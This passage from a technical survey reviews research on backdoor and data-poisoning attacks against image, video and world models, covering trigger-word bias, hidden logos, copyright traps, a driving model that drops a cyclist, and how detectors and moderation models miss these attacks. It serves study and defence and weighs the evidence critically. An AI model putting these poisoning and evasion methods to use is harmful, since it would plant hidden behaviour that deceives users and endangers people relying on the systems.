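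These similarities are not success rates. BLIP also gives fairly high scores to unrelated pictures, such as 0.60 for the clean model's photos of cats and trucks. The frog's score of 0.53 is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and some of those images still showed real cats.

The attack also affected other prompts. After training on 20 pictures of the Merchant, the model produced similar images for dogs, trucks and airplanes, and its FID rose from 40.4 to 91.9. The company would probably notice this before launching the service. But adding one correctly captioned photo of a dog to the training data lowered FID to 49.4. Trucks and airplanes also looked normal again, although the photo showed neither. For the other three memes, FID ended up within about two points of the clean model's.

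It is still doubtful whether a backdoor with a trigger this common meets condition (d), normal behaviour on other inputs, as it was with TWIST's "dog". A phrase that only a small community uses would be harder to discover and could do more harm. Filters that check finished images may not help much either. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker accepts Pepe the Frog, and a classifier that is over 90% accurate across five kinds of unsafe image is right about only 44% of hateful memes.

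### Bias triggered by ordinary words

An image from a backdoored model can also match the prompt and be altered only in details the prompt doesn't specify. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) used pairs of ordinary words as triggers. For example, if a prompt contains both "doctor" and "reading", the doctor in the image is usually dark-skinned.

For the training data, GPT-4 wrote prompts that contained both trigger words and the bias, and Midjourney generated pictures from them. The bias was then deleted from the captions, so a picture of a dark-skinned doctor reading had a caption about a doctor reading. The captions are still true, and about 78% of the pairs passed the CLIP similarity threshold used to filter the LAION-400M dataset. The poisoned set had 400 such pairs. Another 400 ordinary pairs for each trigger word on its own trained the model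 to produce the bias only when both words appear.

LLaVA, another vision-language model, judged the results by answering questions such as "Do you see a dark-skinned person?" On 500 images it agreed with human judges 97.6% of the time about skin colour and 90.4% about a top hat. For each backdoor, Naseh and colleagues wrote or collected 300 prompts of varying length and generated 20 images from each:

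| Trigger words | Bias | Clean model, both words | Backdoored model, both words | Backdoored model, noun only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Chinese, eating | Old | 43.9% | 68.8% | 42.6% |
| professor, cinematic | Female | 8.6% | 68.5% | 59.7% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 20.4% |
| doctor, reading | Dark-skinned | 18.2% | 80.8% | 33.9% |
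| Einstein, writing | Wearing a top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 13.4% |

The first three rows are for SDXL and the others are for Stable Diffusion 2. Naseh and colleagues summarise the increase as four to eight times, but for age it was only 1.6 times. The rates were higher, from 74% to 100%, with a single short prompt per backdoor. An attacker might prefer the lower rates, because users are more likely to notice a bias that appears every time.

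The two-word trigger did not always work as intended, because "professor" alone produced a woman 59.7% of the time, compared with 14.7% in the clean model. Adding "cinematic" made little difference. This backdoor is close to a general change in how the model draws professors, so it fits condition (d) poorly.

The attacker needs control over the training data but not the training itself. The poisoned pairs cost between $13 and $18 to make. When Naseh and colleagues made them 0.2% of a set of 200,000 training samples, the bias stayed well above the clean model's level. Word pairs are also much rarer than single words. Only 791 captions in LAION-400M contain both "doctor" and "reading", so adding 400 poisoned pairs would make a third of those captions poisoned. But nobody has shown that this would be enough to bias a model trained on a dataset of that size.

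The objection doesn't apply to this payload, since users don't ask for the bias and may not know it is there. It is less clear that the bias harms them. More pictures of dark-skinned doctors could correct a bias as easily as create one, and Naseh and colleagues say their method could be used to correct bias. They leave open whether biased pictures change what viewers believe.

### Advertising with and without a trigger

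Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *BAGM*, imagine a fast-food company that pays a technology company to show its brand whenever someone asks for a burger. In their experiments, "burger" produced McDonald's branding, "coffee" Starbucks and "drink" Coca-Cola. They collected about 1,400 branded pictures for the attacks, which targeted Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF.

The attacks change the tokenizer, the text encoder or the image-generating network. Overall, they made the target brands appear more than five times as often as usual. The tokenizer version counts as a backdoor only if condition (a) is read broadly enough to include the model's code.

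The company that runs a generator could plant a backdoor itself, using a word that customers type anyway as the trigger. Customers then couldn't protect themselves by downloading only from official sources. Whether this would be an attack or just undisclosed advertising depends on what the company tells them.

*Silent Branding Attack* by Jang and colleagues describes an attack that needs no trigger. They first fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. This repetition was enough to make the model add the toy to every picture it generated, even for the prompt "a cozy campfire scene".

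To do the same with a logo, they taught SDXL what the logo looked like and had it lightly edit existing pictures until the logo appeared somewhere natural, such as on a backpack. They then redrew only that area and kept the original caption. An automatic detector measured how often models trained on these pictures drew the logo, by comparing possible logos with the real one, and human judges and GPT-4o confirmed its findings. These are the average results for SDXL trained on pictures from Midjourney:

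| Share of training pictures with the logo | No trigger | Trigger "4K, high quality" | Trigger "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |

The version without a trigger fails condition (b). Counting every prompt as a trigger would make that condition exclude nothing and leave condition (d) with no other inputs to apply to. This version is better described as data poisoning that creates a general bias. Jang and colleagues also distinguish it from backdoors, but their reason is that backdoors require access to the model's weights or the code that runs it. That requirement would exclude their own versions with triggers, which change only the training data and meet the four conditions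 reasonably well.

With a trigger, putting the logo in 5% of the training pictures had about the same effect as putting it in all of them without one. Using "4K, high quality" as the trigger would reduce the logo's exposure only a little, because people often add that phrase to their prompts.

Users have not asked for the logo, so the objection fails here too. But the harm may be small. Jang and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people come to prefer things they see often, though they did not test this on generated images. They point out that the same method could insert hate symbols, which would be much worse.

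### Reproducing a copyrighted picture

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who owns the copyright to a picture and wants to sue a company for reproducing it. The company has never trained on the picture, so its model can't normally produce a copy. The attacker therefore hides the picture's parts in the training data.

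A multimodal language model first divides the picture into about five elements and describes each in a phrase. An image generator then draws new scenes around each element, with captions that contain its phrase. None of these scenes looks much like the original, but a model trained on them can put the elements back together when given the trigger, a prompt that combines all the phrases.

Wang and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 in two settings, using 20 target pictures in each and generating 100 images per target. In the first setting, the targets and the other training data were all Pokémon pictures. In the second, the targets came from Midjourney and the rest of the training data came from the web. They counted a generated image as a copy if SSCD, a model built to detect copied images, gave it a similarity above 0.5 to the target.

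| Poison rate | Copies, Pokémon | Copies, Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| 15% | 37.3% | 55.2% |

The Midjourney results are more convincing than the Pokémon results, because the average Pokémon picture already has a similarity of 0.49 to its closest match in the clean data. That is just below the threshold, so an image could pass the test just by showing a fairly similar Pokémon.

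With about 118 poisoned pictures among 60,000 clean ones, the rate for Midjourney targets fell to 1.1%. That would be too low for most payloads, but someone gathering evidence for a lawsuit can generate as many images as they like and keep the best copies. With six poisoned pictures among 10,000, the attack did not work at all.

The claim in the title, that stronger models are easier to attack, has narrower support. Success on the Midjourney targets rose from 18.1% with Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 47.6% with version 1.4, then fell slightly with 1.5. These versions differ mainly in how long they were trained, so the results don't show whether a newer design would be easier to attack.

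Premise 2 does not hold here, because the attacker types the trigger. The attack can still harm the company that trained the model. The objection fails this time because the attacker wants the picture and could not get it from a clean model by asking. The lawsuit is probably the weakest part of the plan, because an SSCD score is not a legal test and the company could argue that the owner had planted the copy.

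### Passing the backdoor on to classifiers

People with too few labelled photographs to train an image classifier sometimes generate more with a diffusion model. In *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026) use this practice to spread a backdoor from one generator to many classifiers, without the attacker taking part in the classifiers' training.

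The Eidolon attack uses one trigger in the prompt and another in the picture. If the prompt contains a common misspelling, such as "ct" for "cat", the generator draws a dog with a certain pattern on it. The person generating the training data labels the picture "cat" because they meant to ask for a cat. A classifier trained on such pictures learns to associate the pattern with cats, so the attacker can later add the pattern to other images to make the classifier label them as cats.

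A careful user might check the labels with an existing vision-language model. To evade this check, Al Nahian and colleagues optimise the pattern so that CLIP mistakes the marked dog for a cat, even after the picture has gone through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. When they used BLIP to check whether such pictures showed the labelled class, 97% passed. Only 0.5% passed with an unoptimised pattern, and a classifier trained on those pictures was barely affected.

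In one test, ResNet-20, a small classifier, was trained on 4,000 real photographs from CIFAR-10 and 10,000 generated pictures. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. The generated data also raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 80.0% to 83.3%, which would give the victim a reason to use the generator.

Al Nahian and colleagues justify the misspellings by noting that people make about 2.5 to 3 spelling mistakes per 100 words, but that may not produce enough triggers. If someone misspells class names 3% of the time and cats are one of ten classes, only 0.3% of prompts will contain a misspelled "cat". That is below the lowest trigger frequency they tested, 0.5%, at which the attack worked 50% of the time. People who generate thousands of pictures also tend to use a script, which would misspell a word every time or never. Triggers that are ordinary words typical of the target class's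 captions avoid this problem, and with them the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time on average across seven classifiers.

The picture of the dog harms nobody, so the objection about simply asking for a harmful image does not apply. Harm comes later, and only if the attacker can get the pattern into an image given to the classifier. The experiments used standard collections of small images and did not test a working product.

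*Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) also studies how a backdoor can pass from a public generator to other people's classifiers. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) reports success with several kinds of images, including traffic signs, and its attacker needs no access to the generator while the victim is using it.

### How many pictures it takes to notice

A user who asks for a "cool car" and gets a cat, or gets a hateful meme and recognises it, can tell from one picture that something is wrong. But a single picture of a dark-skinned doctor is no evidence of a backdoor, because clean models draw dark-skinned doctors too.

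Someone who already suspected that "doctor" and "reading" were the trigger words would need only a few pictures to check. At the rates Naseh and colleagues measured, and treating the pictures as independent, a clean model would draw at least three dark-skinned doctors out of five about 5% of the time, and the backdoored model about 95%. The smaller shift in age, from 43.9% to 68.8%, would take about 40 pictures to detect with the same reliability.

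Finding the right words is much harder. Testing every pair from 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, with five pictures each, would take five million pictures. The search is easier if one trigger word partly activates the backdoor by itself. "Doctor" alone raised the share of dark-skinned doctors from 16.6% to 33.9%. About 65 pictures could reveal that difference, so testing the 1,000 nouns separately would take about 65,000. The tester would still have to know which feature to count and how often a clean model produces it.

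*Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) measures bias more broadly, treating a narrower range of outputs as a stronger bias. This could help when nobody knows which feature to count. In *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe biases that have no explicit visual feature, so a question like "Do you see a top hat?" would not detect them.

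Logos are easier to notice than a change in who appears, but harder to notice than a swapped object. An unfamiliar logo looks normal on one backpack but suspicious when it also appears on a mug and a shop window. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o had trouble identifying individual poisoned training images but could detect the repeated logo when given several together.

For the other two payloads, the number of pictures matters less than who looks at them. Only the copyright owner is likely to type the long prompt that reproduces the picture, and anyone else who did might not recognise the result. A dog labelled "cat" would be obvious, but someone who generates 10,000 training pictures is unlikely to look at them all.

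## Backdoors in video generators and world models

In a video, the target of a backdoor can be a change over time, and the trigger can be a series of inputs. A text-to-video diffusion model treats a clip as one large latent, which starts as noise, and denoises all the frames together using the same formulas as for a single picture. Some of its layers share information between frames to keep the clip consistent. An attacker can use these layers to teach the model a relation between frames, such as showing half of a word early in the clip and the other half later, so that no single frame shows the whole target.

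Other video models generate frames in order. They produce a short chunk of video and use it as input for the next. If z_i is chunk i, a_i is the user's control input at that step and c is the prompt, the probability of the whole video is

p(z_1, …, z_N) = ∏ p(z_i | z_1, …, z_{i−1}, a_1, …, a_i, c)

Each factor depends on every earlier chunk and every control input so far. A sequence of inputs can therefore act as a trigger even if each input is harmless alone. A chunk altered by the backdoor also becomes input for later chunks, so the backdoor may stay active after the trigger ends.

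BadVideo, BadDreamer and BadAction each exploit some of these properties. The evidence for each attack comes from a single paper by its designers.

### BadVideo: a target that no single frame shows

A prompt leaves most of a video open. Someone who requests a man loading strawberries into a car says nothing about a billboard behind him, or about what happens to it during the clip. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BadVideo*, used this freedom for three targets:

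- the two halves of a swear word appear in different frames;
- a politician shown in the background turns into a pig;
- the atmosphere gradually turns to horror.

In this scenario, the attacker is a contractor who fine-tunes a model for a customer and adds poisoned clips to the training data. The text encoder stays frozen, and the trigger is in the prompt, as in attacks on still-image generators.

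To make a poisoned clip, the attacker has a language model rewrite an ordinary caption as two descriptions, one for the opening frame and one for the closing frame. An image generator draws the opening frame and edits it to make the closing one, and a video generator fills in the frames between them. Wang and colleagues estimate that 200 clips cost $6.33 in computing time, excluding fine-tuning, which the customer pays for anyway.

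Two models, LaVie and Open-Sora 1.2, were fine-tuned on 1,000 captioned clips, 20% of them poisoned. A multimodal model was then used to check whether videos generated from 1,000 new captions with the trigger contained the target, and whether they still showed the main content of the prompt. Volunteers also watched 100 of the videos.

| Model and target | Success, multimodal model | Success, volunteers | Prompt content preserved |
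|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie, no backdoor | 0% | 0% | 78.5% |
| LaVie, split word | 84.3% | 92.3% | 74.2% |
| LaVie, politician to pig | 86.5% | 91.6% | 72.8% |
| LaVie, horror | 88.2% | 90.2% | 76.4% |
| Open-Sora, no backdoor | 0% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Open-Sora, split word | 80.5% | 79.5% | 72.6% |
| Open-Sora, politician to pig | 81.6% | 83.3% | 71.0% |
| Open-Sora, horror | 96.4% | 93.5% | 74.9% |

Wang and colleagues call content preservation robust because it stays above 70%. That is fair for LaVie, but Open-Sora's score fell by 15 to 19 percentage points. The supplement to *BadVideo* reports success rates of 86% to 90% on two more models, CogVideoX-5b and Wan2.1. It also says that the split word was judged by whether both halves appeared in any frame. A video that showed the whole word at once would pass, so the success rate doesn't confirm that the model split the word.

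The trigger phrase "camera pans slowly" worked about as well as a rare word. GPT-4o flagged only 1% of prompts containing the phrase as suspicious, compared with 25% for the rare word. But video prompts often include camera movements, so a customer could easily set off this backdoor by accident.

Wang and colleagues did not test backdoor detectors made for still images. They tested content filters, which often examine a video one frame at a time. Two specialised moderation models caught none of the backdoored videos. GPT-4o did better when they warned it that harmful content might unfold over time, and its detection rate depended heavily on how many frames it received:

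| Frames given to GPT-4o | Backdoored videos detected | Time per video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.8 seconds |
| 4 | 20% | 5.0 seconds |
| 8 | 25% | 7.1 seconds |
| 16 | 52% | 12.6 seconds |

Without the warning, GPT-4o detected 12%. It is now an old model, and a current one might do much better. Knowing what to look for also seems harder than seeing the target, since the multimodal model used to measure success found the target more than 80% of the time when asked about it directly. Checking for anything the prompt hadn't mentioned did not help. That test flagged 18% of backdoored videos and 22% of clean ones, because ordinary videos also contain many things the prompt didn't mention.

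### BadDreamer: a rider who disappears

A world model helps a robot or car plan ahead by predicting how its surroundings will change. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks VaViM, an open world model for driving that predicts future frames from a car's front camera. A second network, VaVAM, plans the car's path from VaViM's internal representation of that future. VaViM is an autoregressive model, not a diffusion model, so it generates video token by token.

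The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow, and the backdoor makes VaViM drop that rider from the scene it predicts. Each training example has eight frames. In the poisoned examples, Shuai and colleagues inserted a rider into the first four frames and left the last four as recorded, with no rider, so the model learned that the rider vanishes. The attacker controls only a small share of the model's fine-tuning data and cannot change the planner or the driving paths the planner learns from.

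The effect does reach the planned action. These are the results when the rider appeared in all four input frames:

| Poison rate | Rider missing from all four predicted frames | Planned path unsafe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

A path counted as unsafe if the car should have slowed or yielded but the plan was to keep going. An appendix lists only 28 triggered validation clips for the model with 5% poison, so the percentages may come from a small test.

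Shuai and colleagues attribute the unsafe plans to the rider's disappearance, and results from the clean model partly support this explanation. When the clean model lost the rider, the planner kept going about 66% of the time, compared with 6% when the rider remained. The results at the 2.5% poison rate fit it less well, because they imply that the planner kept going in every case where the rider did not fully disappear. One possible reason is that a rider missing from three of the four frames counts as still present. Another is that the planner uses VaViM's internal representation, which the trigger may corrupt even when the predicted pictures still show a rider.

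Generating frames in order probably helps the attack, because an empty road in one frame seems likely to lead to an empty road in the next. If the four predicted frames were independent, the rider would have to be missing from each one 98% of the time to be missing from all four 92.5% of the time. Shuai and colleagues did not test this effect separately, but they found that the trigger works better when it lasts. In a test that included clips with the rider in only some of the input frames, the rider disappeared 78.4% of the time.

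The backdoor also affects other road users. A rider in blue disappeared 34.2% of the time and a yellow bicycle 39.9%. Shuai and colleagues inserted the blue riders in the same way as the yellow ones, so traces of image editing can't explain most of the effect. But these failures weaken condition (d), normal behaviour on other inputs. Average scores would not reveal them, because the backdoored model had a better FID than the clean one (22.8 against 29.5) and its planner was slightly more accurate on ordinary clips.

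Shuai and colleagues did not test BadDreamer on a moving car, even in simulation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Safe World Models* that researchers should report an attack's success at the deepest level they have demonstrated, which for BadDreamer is the driving plan. A moving car would plan again as it received new camera images, but the approaching rider would still be wearing yellow, so the trigger would remain. Shuai and colleagues tested only one driving system and one kind of trigger, and they tested no defences.

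### From prediction to action

Studies of simulated robots give better evidence that a corrupted world model can change what a machine does. The world models in these studies predict compact internal states instead of video frames.

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) poisoned a world model and then trained a new controller on it with clean data, as an unsuspecting user would. A simulated walking robot scored 961 normally and 42 when a red patch appeared in its camera image. It behaved normally again once the patch was gone. With a clean world model, the patch made no difference.

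In *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the effect could outlast the trigger, a magenta sphere visible for about 16% of each episode. This required an extra loss term for the steps after the sphere disappeared. On one task, the average distance between the robot's actions and the attacker's chosen action during those steps was 0.008 with the term and 0.80 without it, compared with 0.93 for an agent with no backdoor. Even with the term, the effect mostly ended when the sphere disappeared in TD-MPC2, an agent with less memory of earlier images.

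An altered prediction therefore does not necessarily corrupt everything that follows, at least when new camera images keep arriving. *TrojanWorld* also tested three defences adapted from those for classifiers and other learning agents, and none fully removed the backdoor. Corrupted predictions can still cause lasting harm if someone uses them as training data. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes manipulated images that cause a world model to produce such data, which then plants a backdoor in the robot trained on it.

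### BadAction: a sequence of moves that freezes the picture

In interactive video generation, a user moves through a scene while the model generates it, as in a video game. The model continues from its own output, with no camera to correct its mistakes. In *BadAction*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Astra, an interactive model built on Wan2.1. The trigger is a series of four camera movements: straight, left, straight, right. After that, the picture freezes and stops responding to the user.

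The attacker controls both the data and the training loss, then publishes the model. To make the poisoned examples, Wu and colleagues inserted the four movements into a recorded control sequence and froze the video from that point on. They trained on 100 clips with a poison rate of 37.5%, and weighted the loss on poisoned examples three times as heavily as the ordinary loss.

They averaged the structural difference between neighbouring frames after the trigger, where 0 means identical frames. A video counted as frozen if its average was no higher than 0.27, the lowest value among 100 normal videos. By this measure, the attack succeeded 91.0% of the time. A slow but moving video could also pass this test, so the volunteers' judgment matters more. They judged 89.6% of the videos static. Triggers in the starting image succeeded at most 69.4% of the time, and a trigger word in the prompt succeeded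 29.7% of the time.

Wu and colleagues say that the model still works well on ordinary inputs, but its Fréchet video distance, the video counterpart of FID, worsened from 345.7 to 759.1. A user who compared the model with the original might notice the drop in quality. None of the image or word triggers did noticeably better, which suggests that the damage comes more from the fine-tuning than from the choice of trigger.

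Users might also activate the backdoor by accident. If someone chose at random between going straight, left and right, any four moves in a row would have a 1 in 81 chance of matching the trigger, so a session of 100 moves would contain about one match on average. Real camera movements also vary in size, and Wu and colleagues do not report how closely they must match the trigger. Requiring a keyword in the prompt as well would make accidents much rarer, and this combined trigger still worked 84.7% of the time with little further loss of quality. Adding a pattern to the starting image instead of the keyword raised the distance to almost 2,000.

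BadAction is the only one of the three attacks that its designers tested against backdoor detectors made for still images. They ran T2IShield and UFID on 100 triggered and 100 ordinary inputs, with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms:

| Trigger | Detected by T2IShield | Detected by UFID |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the starting image (five kinds) | 90% to 100% | 34% to 54% |
| Word in the prompt | 86% | 49% |
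| Camera movements | 50% | 18% |
| Camera movements and a word | 14% | 11% |

Neither detector examines the control inputs, yet T2IShield caught half of the triggered cases with a precision of 98%, which implies only about one false alarm. Wu and colleagues conclude that the attack bypasses existing detectors, but that seems too strong for the version with camera movements alone. The software can also easily recognise a frozen picture without a backdoor detector, because it registers when the user moves and can check whether the picture has changed.

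## How success is measured, and how this differs from classifiers

An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, so measuring a backdoor in it is a matter of counting. If an attacker wants stop signs with a sticker on them to pass for speed limit signs, a tester can add the sticker to 1,000 pictures of stop signs and count how many get the wrong label. With g for the classifier, t for the trigger and y* for the attacker's label,

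ASR = share of test inputs x for which g(x ⊕ t) = y*

Anyone who repeats the test on the same pictures gets the same number.

A generator produces a picture, and someone has to decide whether it shows the target. Let M(q, ε) be the picture that the model makes from prompt q and starting noise ε, and let J be a judge that outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then

ASR = average of J(M(q ⊕ t, ε)) over prompts q and noise samples ε

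The judge's mistakes now affect the result. Suppose the judge recognises the target in a share s of the pictures that show it, and wrongly reports it in a share f of the others. A true success rate r then appears as

reported rate = s · r + f · (1 − r)

If the judge recognizes 90% of targets (s = 0.9) and wrongly reports a target in 5% of the other images (f = 0.05), a backdoor that works 70% of the time appears to work 64.5% of the time. If the judge misses half of the targets and makes no other mistakes, the same backdoor appears to work 35% of the time.

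The noise matters too, because one prompt can produce many different pictures. A success rate of 60% could mean that every triggered prompt works six times out of ten, or that 60% of them always work and the rest never do. Someone who generates four pictures from one triggered prompt would see the target at least once 97% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

Lin and colleagues point out that classifiers usually take one kind of input and have a uniform structure, while a text-to-image model takes both a prompt and noise and combines several components. A text-to-image model also runs its denoiser many times, and the choice of sampler alone can decide whether a backdoor works, as it did for BadDiffusion. Unlike a classifier's label, a prompt usually describes several things, so if a backdoor is supposed to turn a dog on a beach into a cat on a beach, a good test has to check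 for the beach as well as the cat.

### Five kinds of target

BackdoorDM, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, sorts targets into five types and tests nine published attacks on them. The types need different measures:

| Target | Example | Main measure of success | Is there other content to preserve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | A particular cartoon cat | Pixel error (MSE) | No |
| Patch | A small picture in one corner | Pixel error or a judge | Yes |
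| Added object | A zebra next to the dog | A judge | Yes |
| Replaced object | A cat instead of a dog | A judge | Yes |
| Added style | Black and white | A judge | Yes |

The added-object type is new to the benchmark. Lin and colleagues adapted EvilEdit to turn "dog" into three dogs and BadT2I to add a zebra, but they present only example pictures. The five types do not cover every attack. Chen and colleagues also changed actions when they attacked the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3, and a bias in who appears as a doctor does not fit any of the types well.

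Measuring success is most similar to the classifier case when the target is a fixed image, because pixel error can be calculated without a judge. Results can still be hard to reproduce. Lin and colleagues repeated BadDiffusion's test on celebrity faces with the eyeglasses trigger, a cat as the target and half of the data poisoned. They measured an error of 0.26, while Chou and colleagues had reported 0.00002. Lin and colleagues trained for 50 epochs instead of 100 and suggest that longer training might help.

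For the other types, GPT-4o is the judge. To measure success in replacing a dog with a cat, it answers one question about each triggered picture: "Does this image contain any cat?" To measure content preservation, it lists the other things in the prompt, turns each into a yes/no question and computes the share of yes answers. For "A young man holding a cat on the street", with the cat as the object to replace, the questions are whether the picture contains a man, a young man and a street. If the man looks old, the score is 2/3. A similar test, with questions about every object, measures whether the model still works normally on prompts without the trigger.

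Unlike the method Zhai and colleagues used for BadT2I, this one doesn't need a new classifier for each target. But the success question doesn't cover whether the dog is gone, so a picture of a dog and a cat together would count as a replacement.

### Why no attack leads on both measures

Lin and colleagues tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 meant to replace a dog with a cat. "Rickrolling" is the text encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues. The table also gives success as measured with a vision transformer (ViT), an image classifier that assigns one label to each picture. The CLIP score measures how closely the picture matches a text that describes the target. All values except the CLIP score are percentages.

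| Attack | Success, GPT-4o | Content preservation | Success, image classifier | CLIP score with target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8 | 5.5 | 95.4 | 23.9 |
| Textual inversion | 88.7 | 30.3 | 76.3 | 19.8 |
| EvilEdit | 61.1 | 85.3 | 37.1 | 26.7 |
| DreamBooth | 51.3 | 60.2 | 43.3 | 21.7 |
| BadT2I | 40.3 | 82.2 | 24.8 | 24.9 |

Rickrolling scored low on preservation because Lin and colleagues tested a version that replaces the whole prompt. They trained the encoder to treat every triggered prompt as "A photo of a cat", so the denoiser gets no information about the rest of the scene, such as a beach or a street. This makes it a poor test of whether the method can replace one object. Chen and colleagues tested object replacement on Stable Diffusion 3 with the same training method, but used a target text that kept the rest of the prompt, and the target object appeared in every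 picture.

Textual inversion learns its new word from six pictures of cats. The word's vector probably also encodes the settings of those pictures and dominates the rest of the prompt, though Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

EvilEdit and BadT2I have the opposite problem. They preserve most of the prompt's influence on the picture, including some of what produces a dog. EvilEdit changes how the denoiser processes the vector for "beautiful dog", but in a longer caption the encoder also mixes information about the dog into the vectors for later words. That may be why its success rate is so far below the 100% that Wang and colleagues reported with one short prompt.

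A preservation score can also be high because the backdoor failed. The score appears to cover all triggered pictures, including those where the backdoor did nothing, and a model with no backdoor would preserve almost everything. BadT2I's results on Stable Diffusion 2 fit this explanation, with a success rate of only 8.3% and a preservation score that rose to 92.0%.

BadT2I failed in 59.7% of pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5. If all of those preserved everything, the successful ones would need to preserve only (82.2 − 59.7)/40.3, or about 56%, to give the reported average of 82.2%. The same calculation for EvilEdit gives 76%, so its lead over BadT2I in making good replacements may be larger than the gap between their preservation scores.

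BadT2I did far better with other targets. Its success rate was 99.6% for a patch and 91.3% for a black-and-white style, with content preservation of about 90% for both. Lin and colleagues suggest that these targets are easier because they do not conflict with the prompt. A picture of a dog on a beach can also have a patch in the corner, but replacing the dog means overriding a word still in the prompt.

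This explanation works well for patches, but the evidence for styles is mixed. In Zhai and colleagues' tests of BadT2I, styles had no clear advantage over object swaps. The patch version also trains on real pictures that contain the patch, while the other versions learn from a frozen copy of the denoiser. Conflict with the prompt seems to matter little when the attack changes the text encoder, because the denoiser then no longer receives a clear description of the original object. In Chen and colleagues' attacks on Stable Diffusion 3, replacing an object worked as reliably as adding a style.

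### How the judge changes the result

GPT-4o detected a cat in 61.1% of EvilEdit's triggered images, while the image classifier labelled only 37.1% as cats. EvilEdit scores lower than DreamBooth when the classifier is used to measure success.

Unlike GPT-4o, the classifier has to assign one label to the whole picture, so it may label a cat on a sofa as a sofa. Rickrolling's pictures contain little except a cat, and its success rate as measured by the classifier is 99% of the rate measured by GPT-4o. This ratio falls as content preservation rises, to 86% for textual inversion, 84% for DreamBooth, 62% for BadT2I and 61% for EvilEdit. Relative to GPT-4o, the classifier therefore underrates attacks that keep the rest of the scene, which is one of the things an attacker wants.

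The classifier did no better with dogs, labeling only 49% to 54% of the pictures from ordinary dog prompts as dogs, although Stable Diffusion rarely leaves out a dog. If the classifier also misses about half of the cats in busy scenes, EvilEdit's true success rate could be around 75%, higher than GPT-4o's figure. Neither number is a reliable estimate unless people check a sample of the pictures.

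Wang and colleagues, who planted up to 500 backdoors in one model with Hydra, compared human judgements with an automatic test based on CLIP. The test counted a picture as correct if its similarity to the right text exceeded the 25th percentile of similarities for a clean model's pictures. The two methods often gave similar results, but the CLIP test could be too lenient or too strict. With 250 backdoors planted by BAGM, the method from the advertising attack, people found the target in 59.4% of pictures on ImageNet prompts, while the CLIP test found it in 79.2%. With 500 BAGM backdoors, people accepted 77.2% of the ordinary pictures from MS-COCO captions, while the CLIP test accepted 34.2%.

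By definition, a quarter of the clean pictures used to set the threshold should fall below it, yet only about 5% of the clean model's test pictures failed. The two sets of pictures therefore probably differed.

### What CLIP score and FID leave out

A CLIP score doesn't need a threshold, but it measures how well the image matches the whole text, not just the backdoor target. In the table for dogs and cats, BadT2I has a higher CLIP score than Rickrolling or textual inversion, although it produced a cat less than half as often. The target text probably includes the rest of the caption, so an image of a dog on a beach can still score well against "a cat on a beach".

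*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when it compared pictures with the user's original prompt. For VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole picture, CLIP similarity clearly separated triggered pictures from ordinary ones. For BadT2I and EvilEdit, the two groups overlapped heavily because most of each triggered picture still matched the prompt.

FID is calculated without the prompts. A model that drew a cat for every "dog" and a dog for every "cat" would have almost the same FID as a correct model if the test captions mentioned both animals equally often. FID can still reveal severe damage. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, who developed SemBD, the clean model had an FID of 24.5. IBA, a text encoder attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger, raised it to 48.7. The other six attacks kept it within 0.7 of the clean model's score.

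Comparing pictures in pairs is more sensitive than comparing FID scores. A tester can give the clean and backdoored models the same prompt and noise, then use LPIPS to measure how different the two pictures look. In the SemBD comparison, VillanDiffusion's FID was almost identical to the clean model's, but its LPIPS was 0.67, the largest of the seven attacks. Its pictures looked very different but were of similar overall quality. That difference isn't necessarily damage, because a different picture of a dog may be just as good. To find damage, the tester has to know which prompts to check.

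### Drift on prompts without the trigger

Chen and Zhu looked at prompts close to the target and found, for example, that their backdoored text encoder could no longer handle requests for black and white photos.

They measure this damage in two steps. Let f_c(x) be the vector that the clean encoder gives for prompt x, and f_b(x) the vector from the backdoored encoder. The semantic drift score is

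SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_c(x), f_b(x))

A score of 0 means the vector still points in the same direction. Suppose the clean encoder turns "a grayscale photo of a car" into (1, 0) and the backdoored one turns it into (0.8, 0.6). The cosine is 0.8, so the drift is 0.2. If "a studio photo of a car" moves from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.20), its drift is 0.02, a tenth as much.

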